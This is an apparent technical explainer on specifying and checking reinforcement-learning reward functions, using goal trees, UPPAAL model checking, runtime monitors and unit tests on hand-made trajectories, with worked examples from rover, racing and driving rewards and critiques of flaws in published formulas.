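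Scaling everything to the same range prevents a quantity with large raw values from dominating the total. If the clock term were left in raw seconds, a 30-second manoeuvre would add 5.5 to a cost in which all the other goals together stay below 1. But the divisor used for scaling also acts like a weight. If the designer divides the GPS distance by 50 metres, a one-metre error contributes 0.02 before weighting, but if the divisor is 5 metres, the same error contributes 0.2. The weights in the tree are identical in both cases, so the specification of a module should include the divisor.

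Each edge of the tree has a weight, which is 1 unless the designer changes it. Chan and colleagues use the weights between goals to express priority, which is why collision avoidance has a weight of 3. Weights at the bottom of the tree can also express confidence in a sensor. For example, the weight of 0.3 on the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could reflect training in fog.

GO4RES then compiles the tree into a formula by post-order traversal, which means that it finishes all the subgoals of a goal before it handles the goal itself. At G2 it combines the camera and GPS terms, each with a weight of one half. At G8 it takes the minimum of the two weighted distance terms, and at G3 it averages the result with the bumper term. At the root, the weights 1, 3, 1 and 0.5 add up to 5.5, so it divides each of them by 5.5. With a for the angle, d for the distance to the target, l and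 r for the lidar and radar distances, p for the pressure on the bumper, t for the elapsed time and n for the number of nearby vehicles, the result is

C = (1/5.5) · ½(a + d) + (3/5.5) · ½[min(0.3(1 − l), 1 − r) + p] + (1/5.5) · t + (0.5/5.5) · n

To change a priority, an engineer edits the tree and recompiles it. Anyone reading the formula can trace each term to a goal.

Linking a term to a goal does not guarantee that the term measures that goal. G5 requires a spot with enough room for disabled parking, but its utility function counts the vehicles near the spot, so a narrow space with no vehicles nearby gets a perfect score. The tree makes this mismatch easier to find because it puts the goal and its measurement next to each other.

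### One moment in the parking lot

A hand calculation with invented readings shows how the parts combine. The rover is almost parallel to the markings (a = 0.1) and fairly close to the centre of the spot (d = 0.3). The lidar detects an object nearby (l = 0.2), while the radar measures more room in front (r = 0.6). The rover has not hit anything (p = 0), has used half of its time (t = 0.5) and has a few vehicles near its target (n = 0.4).

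The distance term at G8 is min(0.3 × 0.8, 1 × 0.4) = min(0.24, 0.40) = 0.24. The table shows each part's share of the root after compilation and what it adds to the cost.

| Goal | Value now | Share of the root | Adds to the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| G6 Alignment | 0.10 | 9.1% | 0.009 |
| G7 Centring | 0.30 | 9.1% | 0.027 |
| G8 Distance from objects | 0.24 | 27.3% | 0.065 |
| G9 No impact | 0 | 27.3% | 0 |
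| G4 Speed | 0.50 | 18.2% | 0.091 |
| G5 Room at the spot | 0.40 | 9.1% | 0.036 |
| Total | | | 0.229 |

The total is a cost, so the rover should minimise it. Most reinforcement-learning libraries maximise the number they receive, and the compiled formula, which Chan and colleagues name `Rover_reward_fn`, has no minus sign. They note that minimising a function is the same as maximising its negative. An engineer who passes the formula to an ordinary learner has to negate it first, or the rover will learn to press against obstacles and waste time.

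### The sensor that nobody trusts

The weight of 0.3 is meant to reduce the lidar's influence, but at these readings it increases it. With equal weights, the node would compare 0.8 for the lidar with 0.4 for the radar and return the radar's value, the minimum. The lower weight shrinks the lidar's value to 0.24, which is the smaller of the two, so the lidar sets the result instead. Trusting the lidar less therefore lowers the total cost from 0.273 to 0.229 and makes the rover's position look safer.

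Readings like these are common. The lidar sets the result whenever 0.3(1 − l) is smaller than 1 − r. If both readings are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, this happens 85% of the time, compared with 50% for equal weights. A designer who knows that the lidar is broken might set its weight to 0, which would remove its term from a sum. In a minimum, a weight of 0 makes the result 0 at every step, whatever the radar detects, so the rover is no longer penalized for driving close to objects.

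The choice of the minimum is doubtful even with equal weights. Chan and colleagues choose it to promote the greatest distance from the nearest object that either sensor detects. Here, that object is at 0.2, which is the minimum of the two *distances*. But the compiled formula takes the minimum of their *complements*, 0.8 and 0.4, and so picks 0.4, which comes from the sensor that reports more free space. The designer may have chosen the minimum with distances in mind, before the compiler replaced them with their complements.

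Taking the maximum would fix both problems. With equal weights, it gives 0.8, the cost of the nearest object. With a weight of 0.3 on the lidar, it gives max(0.24, 0.40) = 0.40, so the result comes from the trusted radar. With a weight of 0 on the lidar, the result depends only on the radar.

The compiler did what the tree specified, so the fault is in the specification, even though every module in the tree has a purpose, a sensor, a range and a weight. The modular structure does make the fault easier to isolate, because an engineer can test the G8 node on two numbers, without a rover. Setting the lidar's weight to 0 and checking whether the node returns the radar's value would be enough to find it.

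### What GO4RES has shown so far

Chan and colleagues give two proof-of-concept demonstrations and call their results preliminary. They report no measured gain. They do not compare a rover trained on the compiled formula with one trained on a handwritten reward, or count the errors that the tree prevented. They acknowledge that an experienced developer could arrive at the same formula without the tree. They argue that the tree is easier to read and change, which is plausible, but they did not test this on developers. An expert still has to choose the goals, the measurements and the weights. Schwan and Glesner also work with trees of goals, and in *Iterative Environment Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Goal-Oriented Specification* they describe finding an effective specification and translating it into a training environment as still difficult.

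The second demonstration also leaves part of the compilation rules unclear. Chan and colleagues reconstruct a goal tree from an existing formula that other researchers used to evolve an antenna for ST5, a NASA space mission. Three of the formula's five terms concern the voltage standing wave ratio, a measure of how much of the signal the antenna reflects, and the other two concern the antenna's gain. In the first version of the tree, all five terms hang directly from the root. In the second, the three reflection terms share one parent and the two gain terms share another, so a designer can adjust each group with one weight.

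Under the rule that GO4RES applies to the rover, this regrouping would change the objective. Five terms under one root would each get a share of 1/5. In two equally weighted groups, each of the three reflection terms would get ½ × ⅓ = 1/6 and each of the two gain terms ½ × ½ = 1/4, so a gain term would count 50% more than a reflection term. The antenna formulas in the paper avoid this only because they add the terms without dividing. Chan and colleagues leave the formal definition of how values combine to a later paper. Until the rule is settled, an engineer who reorganizes a tree should compile it before and after and check that both formulas give the same values.

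### What the modules still share

Even when the modules and the formula are correct, the agent receives only the sum of the modules, so it can accept a loss in one for a larger gain in another. Summing therefore does not preserve the KAOS meaning of AND. A rover that is perfectly centred but at the worst possible angle completely fails one of the two subgoals of G2, yet it gets a cost of 0.5, the same as a rover that is halfway wrong on both.

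As with the stalled van, the weights alone do not settle such trades. In the rover's tree, avoiding collisions has three times the weight of finishing quickly. A one-step bump at full pressure adds 3/5.5 × ½ ≈ 0.27 to the cost. Suppose that the episode lasts until the rover has parked, that the clock term rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 100 steps, and that there is no discounting. Parking at step 50 instead of step 60 then avoids a clock cost of (0.51 + 0.52 + … + 0.60)/5.5 ≈ 1.0, which is more than the cost of three full-pressure bumps. A designer who reads the weights as "safety matters three times as much as speed" would not expect this, and testing the collision module or the clock module alone would not reveal it.

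Code that runs after the sum can connect the modules more tightly. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, a guide for a framework that trains legged robots, describes a loop that adds up the terms and can then clip the total at zero. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config* lists this option as on by default. A good reason to clip is that an unskilled robot collects mostly penalties, and if every step loses points, its best option may be to fall over at once and end the episode.

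But clipping also limits how much a penalty can subtract. The car that scrapes past the stalled van earns 10 points for progress in the step where it touches the van and loses 50 for the collision. Clipping turns that step's −40 into 0, so the whole drive earns 290 points instead of 250, compared with 100 for waiting behind the van. Raising the collision weight from 50 to 5,000 makes no difference, because the clipped reward for that step is still 0. Even though the collision module works correctly and its weight looks severe in the configuration file, it can cancel at most the progress points earned in the same step.

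Sometimes a reward can be repaired without changing its terms. If the episode ends at the first contact and there is no clipping, the car earns 100 − 50 = 50 points by hitting the van and 100 by waiting, so waiting is better even with the original weight. With clipping, the collision subtracts nothing and both choices earn 100. The condition that ends the episode and the clipping option are therefore part of the reward's specification, even though neither is a reward term. Some requirements, such as stopping before turning, also depend on the order of events. A module for these needs memory, which MOVEMO provides by building modules as state machines.

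## How is a reward function checked against written requirements before training?

In MOVEMO, Mallozzi and colleagues build one state machine for each goal. These machines are small enough for model checking, so a designer can compare the reward with written requirements before training.

The designer models the reward as state machines in UPPAAL, a model-checking tool, and then writes the requirements as logical formulas. UPPAAL either confirms that a formula holds throughout the model or returns a counterexample, a run that ends in a violation. The designer corrects the model until every formula holds. A translator then turns the model into a program for LARVA, which generates a runtime monitor from it. During training, the monitor gives the agent its rewards and records which states the agent visits.

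### A model with two reward values

UPPAAL's state machines are timed automata. An automaton has locations and edges between them, and a timed automaton can also use clocks, for example to measure how long a car has been standing still. An edge can have a guard, a condition that must be true before the automaton can take the edge, and an update, which changes variables. Two automata can move together when one has an edge marked `event!`, which sends a signal, and the other has an edge marked `event?`, which waits for it.

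Mallozzi and colleagues introduce the notation with a small example that has two automata. One represents the environment and produces a new value of a variable x, and the other sets the reward.

```
environment:   event!                 x := new reading
reward:        event?   if x <= 20    reward := 1
               event?   if x > 20     reward := -1
```

They write requirements with the operator AG, which means "in every state of every run". The example has two:

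AG(reward = 1 ∨ reward = −1)

AG(x > 20 ⇒ reward < 0)

The two requirements are that the reward is always 1 or −1, and that it is negative whenever x is above 20. Mallozzi and colleagues consider it easy to see that both hold. But according to UPPAAL's documentation, the tool checks the guards first, then runs the sender's update, and then the receiver's. If the model is taken literally, the reward automaton therefore compares the *old* value of x with 20. For example, if x starts at 0, the reward starts at 1, and the first reading is 30, the automaton compares 0 with 20.

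| | x | Reward | x > 20 ⇒ reward < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | holds |
| After the reading of 30 | 30 | 1 | fails |

UPPAAL would return this one-step run as a counterexample. The other formula also fails if the reward starts at 0, because AG covers the initial state too. The designer can remove the delay by moving the comparison into the reward automaton's update, `reward := (x <= 20 ? 1 : -1)`, which runs after x has changed. The mistake does no harm in this example, which only explains the notation, but it is easy to miss even in a three-line model.

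A model checker searches for such runs by starting in the initial state and following every edge whose guard is true. It stores each new combination of locations and variable values and continues from there until no new combinations appear. The search can finish only if the number of combinations is finite, so integers in UPPAAL have fixed bounds, and assigning a value outside them aborts the verification.

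### A racing car with several goals

Mallozzi and colleagues tried MOVEMO in TORCS, The Open Racing Car Simulator. The agent controls the steering, accelerator and brake. It receives the car's speed, angle, damage and position across the track, plus readings from 19 sensors that measure the distance to the track's edge and 36 that measure the distance to other cars. The reward model covers five goals.

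| Goal | States | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the middle of the road | centre, limit of the road, off to the left, off to the right | depends on the distance from the middle, with an extra penalty for continuing to steer the wrong way |
| Keep to 100 km/h | straight, curve | depends on the distance from 100 km/h, and favours lower speeds before a curve |
| Avoid damage | normal, damage | a constant penalty each time the car takes damage |
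| Avoid getting stuck | stuck | a penalty for not moving forward, and encouragement to steer hard |
| Avoid other cars | several distances, on each of four sides | a penalty for being close |

At any moment the car is in one state of each automaton. Each of these states gives a reward. The monitor combines the rewards into one number, but Mallozzi and colleagues do not give the formula.

The verified model has 6 automata with 21 states in total. UPPAAL has to search many more combinations than that because the search also covers the signals' values. Speed and position are continuous, so the designer gives each signal a lower bound, an upper bound and a step size, and simple automata produce the values. The study doesn't report its step sizes, so the ones used here are invented. With 41 speeds (0 to 200 km/h in steps of 5), 21 positions, 37 angles and two damage values, there are 63,714 combinations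 of readings. Halving the step size for speed, position and angle raises this to about 485,000.

Coarse speed steps in the model can hide a fault. Suppose the goal is 100 km/h and the reward should be negative when the car is more than 10 km/h too slow, but the code makes it negative only when the car is more than 15 km/h too slow. The reward is then wrong at 88 km/h. If the model contains only multiples of 10, UPPAAL checks 80 km/h, where the reward is correctly negative, and 90 km/h, where the requirement does not yet apply, so the formula passes. With steps of 5, it also checks 85 km/h and finds the fault.

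Mallozzi and colleagues gave good states positive rewards and deviations negative ones, so a requirement can refer simply to the sign. They print two of the requirements that they verified. One concerns a car that misses its goal speed on a straight road. In slightly simpler notation, it is

AG(straight ∧ goal − speed > 10 ⇒ speed reward < 0)

The sentence that introduces this formula mentions any deviation of more than 10 km/h, but the formula covers only cars that are too slow. At 150 km/h, goal − speed is −50, so the condition is false and the formula allows any reward. A reward function that gave a large bonus for speeding would pass. Writing |goal − speed| > 10 instead would cover both directions.

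### A requirement that any reward satisfies

The other printed requirement concerns good driving. Mallozzi and colleagues describe it in words: a car in the centre of the road, without damage and within 10 km/h of its goal speed, should get a positive total reward. The formula is

AG(centre ∧ straight ∧ no damage ∧ speederror < 10 ∧ goal − speed > 10 ⇒ combined reward > 0)

`speederror` is undefined, but it most naturally means the distance from the goal speed, |goal − speed|. The condition then requires this distance to be both below 10 and above 10. At 85 km/h, the car is 15 km/h too slow, so the error is not below 10. At 95 km/h, the car is only 5 km/h too slow, so the error is not above 10. Because no speed meets both conditions, the formula holds for every reward function, even one that subtracts 1,000 points at every step.

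Logicians call such a formula vacuously true. An implication is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false, so it cannot be false if its condition is never true. For the same reason, "every car in this car park is red" is true when the car park is empty.

`speederror` could also be a signed number, speed minus goal. A car more than 10 km/h too slow then has an error below −10, and therefore below 10, so the condition can be true. But the formula then requires a positive reward for an undamaged car standing still in the middle of the road, 100 km/h below its goal. Neither reading matches the description in words. The formula would match if the last condition were removed and `speederror` were the distance from the goal speed. That condition looks copied from the requirement about slow cars, and the formula that Mallozzi and colleagues ran may have been correct.

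In the experience of Beer and colleagues, quoted in Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing*, typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Those passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment. Nobody has published a comparable figure for reward functions, but the same reasoning applies to them.

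An engineer can detect a vacuous pass by making the formula harder to satisfy and checking it again. Ball and Kupferman describe replacing one part of the formula at a time with its most demanding value, which for a conclusion is "false". If the formula still passes with a false conclusion, its condition never occurs. In UPPAAL, which writes AG as `A[]`, the engineer can check directly whether the condition occurs by using the operator `E<>`. According to UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries*, this operator looks for at least one path with a state where the condition holds.

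```
A[] (good_driving and error < 10 and goal - speed > 10) imply total > 0
    passes

E<> (good_driving and error < 10 and goal - speed > 10)
    fails: the model has no such state
```

The most demanding value for a part of the condition is "true", which has the same effect as deleting that part. Suppose the engineer deletes "no damage" from the corrected formula and it still passes. Then a damaged car in the centre of the road at the right speed also gets a positive total reward, which the original check did not show. This may be intended, or the damage penalty may be too small.

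Some faults in requirements can be found without a reward model. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* calls a specification inherently vacuous if it can be mutated into a simpler equivalent, and shows that this is the same as being vacuously satisfied in all systems. If `speederror` is a distance, the requirement about good driving is inherently vacuous because it is equivalent to "true". A tool could reject it before anyone builds an automaton.

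These checks would not expose the gap in the requirement about slow cars. Its condition does occur and both parts of it matter, but no part applies to fast cars. An engineer can find such gaps by changing the model instead of the formula, which is how model checking adopted the idea of coverage from software testing. If the engineer changes the speed reward above 110 km/h to +1,000 and every requirement still passes, none of them covers speeding.

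Mallozzi and colleagues warn that writing temporal formulas is error-prone and requires mathematical expertise, and they planned to adopt friendlier notations. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that uses such a notation. Engineers fill in requirement templates in restricted English, and a generator turns them into formal statements for model checkers and a theorem prover. The results become evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The case studies include a mail delivery robot and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle. The process verifies control software rather than rewards, but a reward's requirements could go through the same templates. For each template of the form "if P, then Q", the generator could also produce a check of whether P can occur.

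### From the verified model to the training run

After verification, MOVEMO converts the automata into a LARVA monitor. The conversion keeps guards and updates, turns clocks into timers, and turns the channels between automata into listeners for simulator events. Mallozzi and colleagues conclude that, because the monitor behaves like the verified automaton, its rewards are guaranteed to meet the requirements.

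That guarantee depends on the translation and could fail in the small example. The example's guard reads the old value of x in UPPAAL, but the translated guard may read the new value because LARVA receives events from the running simulator. For a reading of 30, the monitor would then give −1 and the model 1. The monitor would be right here, but in another case the model could be. An engineer can check for such differences by running both on the same recorded readings and comparing the rewards.

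Mallozzi and colleagues compared their reward with a handwritten one that others had already used in TORCS. With v for the car's speed, θ for its angle to the track and p for its position across the track, this benchmark is

R = v cos θ − v sin θ − v |p|

The reward function rewards speed along the track and penalises sideways movement and distance from the middle. As printed, the sideways penalty uses the sine of the heading angle, which is negative on one side, so turning that way adds reward. A car in the middle of the road receives 1.41v for heading 45 degrees to that side but only v for driving straight. The code presumably uses the absolute value of the sine. Checking AG(R ≤ v), which requires that the reward never exceed v, would have caught the error in the printed version.

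Both agents learned with DDPG, an algorithm that suits continuous actions such as steering. Each run ended when the agent had completed 20 laps, and the figures are averages over 100 runs.

| | Benchmark, no opponents | MOVEMO, no opponents | Benchmark, with opponents | MOVEMO, with opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 3.4 | 2.1 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Episodes | 302.8 | 146.2 | 1,312.7 | 925.7 |
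| In the centre of the road | 60.9% | 83.6% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Stuck | 5.3% | 4.6% | 29.7% | 37.2% |

Compared with the benchmark agent, the MOVEMO agent needed 38% less time and about half as many episodes on an empty track. With other cars on the track, it needed 29% fewer episodes but only 8% less time, and it got stuck more often. Mallozzi and colleagues acknowledge the weaker performance among other cars and think the reward can be improved further.

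This comparison doesn't measure the benefit of verification, because the two reward functions encourage different driving. The benchmark agent earns more the faster it drives, while the MOVEMO agent aims for 100 km/h and slows down for curves, behavior that is probably easier to learn. MOVEMO also adds penalties for damage, for getting stuck and for closeness to other cars. Those additions could explain the faster learning even without model checking.

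The time spent in the centre of the road is not independent evidence either, because both reward functions encourage centring and MOVEMO has a separate goal for it. An agent that spends more time there has learned to do what it is rewarded for, but this does not show that its reward function is better. Lap times or the number of collisions would have been more informative.

Mallozzi and colleagues say that checking requirements helped them fix mistakes in their reward functions, but they do not list the mistakes or report what an agent would have learned from the uncorrected functions. A study could isolate the effect of verification by training one agent on the first draft of the UPPAAL model and another on the fully corrected version.

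### What a proof leaves open

A formula that passes holds for every combination of readings in the model. Some combinations may be physically impossible, such as a high speed in a car that is stuck against a wall. These combinations can cause false alarms, but they don't make a pass less reliable.

The proof covers only readings at the steps within the chosen range, and it doesn't cover how one situation leads to another. The environment automata produce readings within a range but do not simulate a car on a road, so the printed requirements concern only the reward at one moment. Requirements of this kind would not detect the problem with the stalled van.

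To catch that problem, the model would need the road as well: the car's position in steps of 10 metres, the van at 100 metres, a choice between waiting and passing, and a running total of the reward. Since waiting earns 100 points, the designer could then require

AG(finished ∧ touched ⇒ total < 100)

and UPPAAL would return the drive in which the car touches the van and earns 250. This is feasible for one straight road. For a racing track with other drivers, the designer would have to model how all the cars move, and part of the appeal of reinforcement learning is that nobody has to write such a model.

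The proof also doesn't cover the learned policy. MOVEMO had a state for being stuck and penalized it, but with opponents the agent was still stuck 37.2% of the time. Even when the penalty is correct in every state, the agent may not learn how to get unstuck.

### Rewards generated from a specification

MOVEMO's designers write the reward and the requirements separately and then compare them. Another approach derives the reward from a specification of the task. The earlier form of this approach is the reward machine, which *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines as a finite set of states with a starting state, a rule for moving between states, and a separate reward function for each state. Three lines are enough to define a reward machine for stopping before a turn.

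| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stopped | the car stops | Stopped | 0 |
| Not stopped | the car turns | Failed | −10 |
| Stopped | the car turns | Done | +10 |

The same turn earns 10 points or loses 10, depending on what happened before. An agent that observes only its current position and speed cannot predict which. The usual solution is to add the machine state to the agent's observations. Q-learning then keeps two estimates for turning at the junction, one for "stopped" and one for "not stopped".

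In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) ran experiments with rewards computed from monitors written in the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which describes allowed sequences of events. An RML monitor reads the events so far and returns one of four verdicts, and a program computes the reward from that verdict. The verdict "true" never occurred in these experiments, so it needed no reward.

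| Verdict | Meaning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True | the events match, and nothing later can change that | none needed |
| Currently true | the events match, but later ones could break the match | 100 |
| Currently false | the events do not match yet, but still could | 0 |
| False | no continuation can match | −40 |

The agent had to visit the letters A, B, C and D in order on a grid. In an older system, RMLGym, the agent received the rewards but could not see the monitor's state. It failed to learn the task reliably in 1,000 episodes, even though Donnelly and colleagues had searched for its best learning settings. Agents that could see the monitor's state learned the task even without intermediate rewards for progress, so seeing the state probably explains their success. Because one version removed only the intermediate rewards, this comparison is more informative than MOVEMO's about what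 caused the improvement.

The result also suggests a possible weakness in the racing study. The stuck penalty depends on how long the car has been slow, and the centring reward depends on the previous steering action. The agent's listed inputs include neither, so identical inputs can bring different rewards. This may have contributed to the time the car spent stuck, although Mallozzi and colleagues did not test it.

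### Does the generated reward ask for the same thing?

Even if the specification is correct, the agent that maximises the reward generated from it may not be the one most likely to meet the specification. Suppose the specification is "reach the parking space" and the reward is 1 on arrival. A short route takes one step but succeeds only half the time, while a long one takes eleven steps and always succeeds. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected return is 0.5 for the short route and 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 for the long one, so the agent chooses the short route and fails half the time.

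With a discount factor of 0.99, the long route is worth about 0.90, so the agent prefers it. But if that route takes 101 steps, its value falls to 0.37 and the agent again prefers the unreliable one. Alur and colleagues prove that for any discounted reward, even one that depends on the agent's entire history, there are transition probabilities under which the best policy is not the one most likely to reach the goal. The same holds for specifications of the form "always stay safe".

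Averaging the reward over an endless run, instead of discounting it, avoids the problem for both kinds of specification, but not for all others. Alur and colleagues show that for "return to this place again and again", no single reward machine preserves the best policy in every environment. Designers who use a discounted reward should compare the discount factor with the number of steps their task takes.

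Intermediate rewards can also change the task. Donnelly and colleagues add 10 points whenever the monitor's state changes, because a change usually means progress. A specification might allow any number of A events followed by the same number of Bs. Each A then raises the monitor's count, which changes its state and earns 10 points. If the agent can produce one A per step forever, doing so is worth 10/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.9, that is 100, slightly less than the 109 for one A followed by one B. With 0.95, producing As forever is worth 200 and finishing after one A and one B is worth only 114.5, so the agent does best by never finishing. The grid in these experiments did not allow such a loop, but the specification alone does not prevent it.

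A specification can also be correct but too coarse to learn from. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives an example with nine rooms, in which the agent has to pass through a middle region to reach the goal. Part of that region is a trap, and entering it satisfies the first half of the task but makes the second half impossible. The paper's program, AutoSpec, compares the starting points from which the agent succeeded with those from which it failed, and removes the trap from the region. It can also narrow a target, add a waypoint or search for another route.

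Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any trajectory that satisfies AutoSpec's refined specification also satisfies the original. The refinement therefore can't permit anything the designer ruled out, but it also keeps any mistake in the original. If the designer forgot to exclude collisions, every refinement AutoSpec produces could still allow them, unless the agent's experience happened to lead AutoSpec to exclude the states where they occur.

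### What more expressive monitors add

A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can count only up to a fixed limit. A designer can build a machine that accepts N As followed by N Bs for any particular N, but no single machine works for every N. An RML specification can store N in a variable. It can also read a value from an event, such as the distance the agent has just moved north, and require the agent to move the same distance south.

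Donnelly and colleagues tested this with a task in which the letter A showed a number N from 1 to 10. The agent then had to visit B, C and finally D, N times. They compared the RML monitor with counting reward automata, an earlier extension that adds counters to reward machines, and ran each method 20 times for each N. For N up to 3, the RML agent learned faster than an ordinary Q-learning agent with a counting automaton, but slower than a version of that agent that also learned from counterfactual experience, meaning what would have happened in other machine states. For N above 3, both agents with counting automata failed, while the RML agent learned the task for every N up to 10.

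The failure above 3 occurred because Donnelly and colleagues had built the counting automata to recognise only the numbers 1 to 3, a limit they call arbitrary. A larger automaton could have recognised 10 as well, with more work for its designer. The differences in learning speed are hard to interpret because the rewards had different proportions. In the RML version, finishing the task earned ten times as much as one step of progress, while every advance in the counting automaton, including the last, earned one point.

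The clearer advantage is a smaller specification. In another task, the agent sees A some number of times and then B. It must then go to C if it saw A fewer than M times, and to D otherwise. A reward machine needs a separate branch for each count up to M, and so does a counting automaton, because its counters can distinguish only zero from non-zero. The RML specification stores the count and compares it with M, so it stays the same size however large M is. Donnelly and colleagues counted branches but did not measure how much time people needed or how many mistakes they made.

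This flexibility makes verification harder. The monitor for an unlimited count can have infinitely many states, so a model checker cannot visit them all, and basic Q-learning loses its guarantee of finding the best policy. Donnelly and colleagues avoided both problems by limiting N. They did not settle which questions about RML monitors an algorithm can always decide. An exhaustive search like MOVEMO's requires similar limits, so a designer who needs unlimited counting has to rely more on tests.

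A short specification can also be wrong. For the task with C and D, Donnelly and colleagues set M to 3 and print this rule, shortened here:

```
C<n> = if (n > 2.5)  visit C  else  visit D
```

The variable n holds the number of As, so the printed rule sends the agent to C after three or more and to D after one or two, the opposite of what the task description requires. The mistake does not affect their results, because they used this specification only to count branches, but an agent trained on the printed rule would learn to go to the wrong letter. A single handwritten sequence, A, B, C, reveals the mistake, because the printed rule rejects it even though it satisfies the task description.

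## How is a reward function unit-tested on hand-made trajectories?

The sequence A, B, C is a small unit test with an obvious expected result. The expected result is harder to decide for a numerical reward, because few people could say whether a good drive deserves 300 points or 3,000. But Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that it is sometimes easy to judge one trajectory better than another. An engineer can therefore write a few short trajectories, rank them from best to worst, add up the reward for each, and assert that the totals are in the same order.

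```python
def total(states):
    return sum(reward(a, b) for a, b in zip(states, states[1:]))

arrive = drive(metres=300)
crash  = drive(metres=150, contact_at_end=True)
parked = stand(seconds=30)

assert total(arrive) > total(parked) > total(crash)
```

The helpers `drive` and `stand` write out one state per second for a car that moves at 10 metres per second or stands still. Suppose the reward is 1 point per metre, minus 100 for a collision. Arriving earns 300 points, crashing halfway earns 150 − 100 = 50, and standing still earns 0. The assertion fails because crashing earns more than standing still.

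The test needs no agent or training and runs in milliseconds. The usual alternative is to train a policy and watch what it does. This is resource-intensive, as Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues note in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), and designers may end up fitting the reward to one learning algorithm. A reward test takes a trajectory as input, whereas a test of a trained agent has the agent produce one. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, a test case is a starting state and a random seed, and a check passes or fails the trajectory that the agent produces.

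Trajectories in one comparison should start in the same state. Muslimani and colleagues prove, for tasks that never end, that potential-based shaping always preserves the order of two trajectories if they share a starting state, and can reverse it if they don't. In a short handwritten trajectory without discounting, shaping adds φ(last state) − φ(first state) to the total. If the potential φ is the distance travelled, a trajectory that crashes at 150 metres therefore gains 150 points. With a collision penalty of 200, its total rises from −50 to +100, and the test fails. If the episode really ends at the crash, the agent collects those points too, so the reward function has a real fault, which can be fixed by setting φ to zero in final states.

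### Single modules and relations

Tests of single modules are closer to ordinary unit tests, because a module's specification defines its correct output. The useful inputs are those where the code's behaviour changes. For example, a module might penalise the car when its time gap to the vehicle ahead, computed as distance divided by speed, is less than two seconds.

```python
assert gap_penalty(distance=20, speed=10) == 0   # exactly two seconds
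assert gap_penalty(distance=19, speed=10) < 0    # slightly closer
assert gap_penalty(distance=5,  speed=0)  == 0   # standing in a queue
```

The first two lines check the boundary and the sign. The third catches a division by zero, which in some numerical libraries produces an infinite value instead of an error. Another test can feed the module thousands of random inputs and check that the output stays within its stated range.

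An engineer can also test how the reward changes when the trajectory changes. Mirroring a drive from left to right should leave its total reward unchanged, but the sideways penalty in the printed TORCS benchmark would have failed this test. Driving in a circle back to the start should earn no reward for progress. Increasing a harm should never increase the reward. These tests don't require knowing the correct total, so they can run on any number of generated trajectories, like the replacement test for leaked reasoning.

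The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows why the last relation should be strict. As Knox and colleagues reproduce it, the reward for one step is

r = Δd + 0.05 Δv − 0.00002 Δc − 2 Δs − 2 Δo

where d is the distance covered in metres, v the speed in km/h, c the collision damage, and s and o the shares of the car that overlap the pavement and the opposite lane. Each Δ is a change since the previous step. Driving onto the pavement therefore costs 2 points, and driving off it again gives 2 points back. By this formula, a car that covers 800 metres of a one-kilometre trip on the pavement earns exactly as much as a car that stays on the road. A test that a longer stay on the pavement "never pays more" would pass, because the totals are equal. A test that it must cost more would fail.

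### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues developed eight sanity checks and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten of these closely, mostly with help from the publications' authors. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a problem, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Finding |
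|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | the reward covers how to drive, not only the outcome | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping; none of the 8 examined closely discussed guarantees of its safety |
| Preference order | a worse trajectory has a higher return | 7 of 9 |
| Indifference points | the reward tolerates too much risk | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | the reward encourages bad behaviour seen in the trained agent | one mild case |
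| Missing attributes | nothing measures an outcome that matters | not counted |
| Redundant attributes | two terms measure the same outcome | not counted |
| Trial-and-error design | designers tuned the reward until the agent did well | 8 of 8 that described their process |
| Incomplete description | the publication omits part of the reward, discount factor, time step or ending conditions | 9 of 10 |

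Only the checks on order and risk translate directly into automatic tests. The others mostly require someone to read the reward function and think about it. Once someone has seen a loophole, an engineer can turn it into a test by editing the bad trajectory just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original earns more, the engineer adds the pair to the test suite to guard against the same loophole reappearing.

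For the preference check, Knox and colleagues used the same three trajectories as the code above. One of the ten tasks they examined closely did not allow collisions, so the check covered nine reward functions. The table gives the estimated undiscounted returns for five of them.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's own reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, city driving | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
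| Two-level planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Intersections with blocked views | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive, driving through crowds | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

If damage runs from 0 to 1, as Knox and colleagues report, CARLA's formula subtracts 0.00002 points for destroying the car, as much as the car earns for moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. The weight is so small that it may have been chosen for damage in a different unit, and a test of the weighted term would have revealed the mismatch. Even in another unit, the formula would still rank the trajectories in the wrong order unless damage readings exceeded about 25 million.

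CIRL deducts 100 points for a collision, but the car earns 60 points every tenth of a second at 60 km/h. In the two-level planner, which combines a learned policy with a motion planner, the crash scores higher mainly because standing still loses so many points for missing the target speed.

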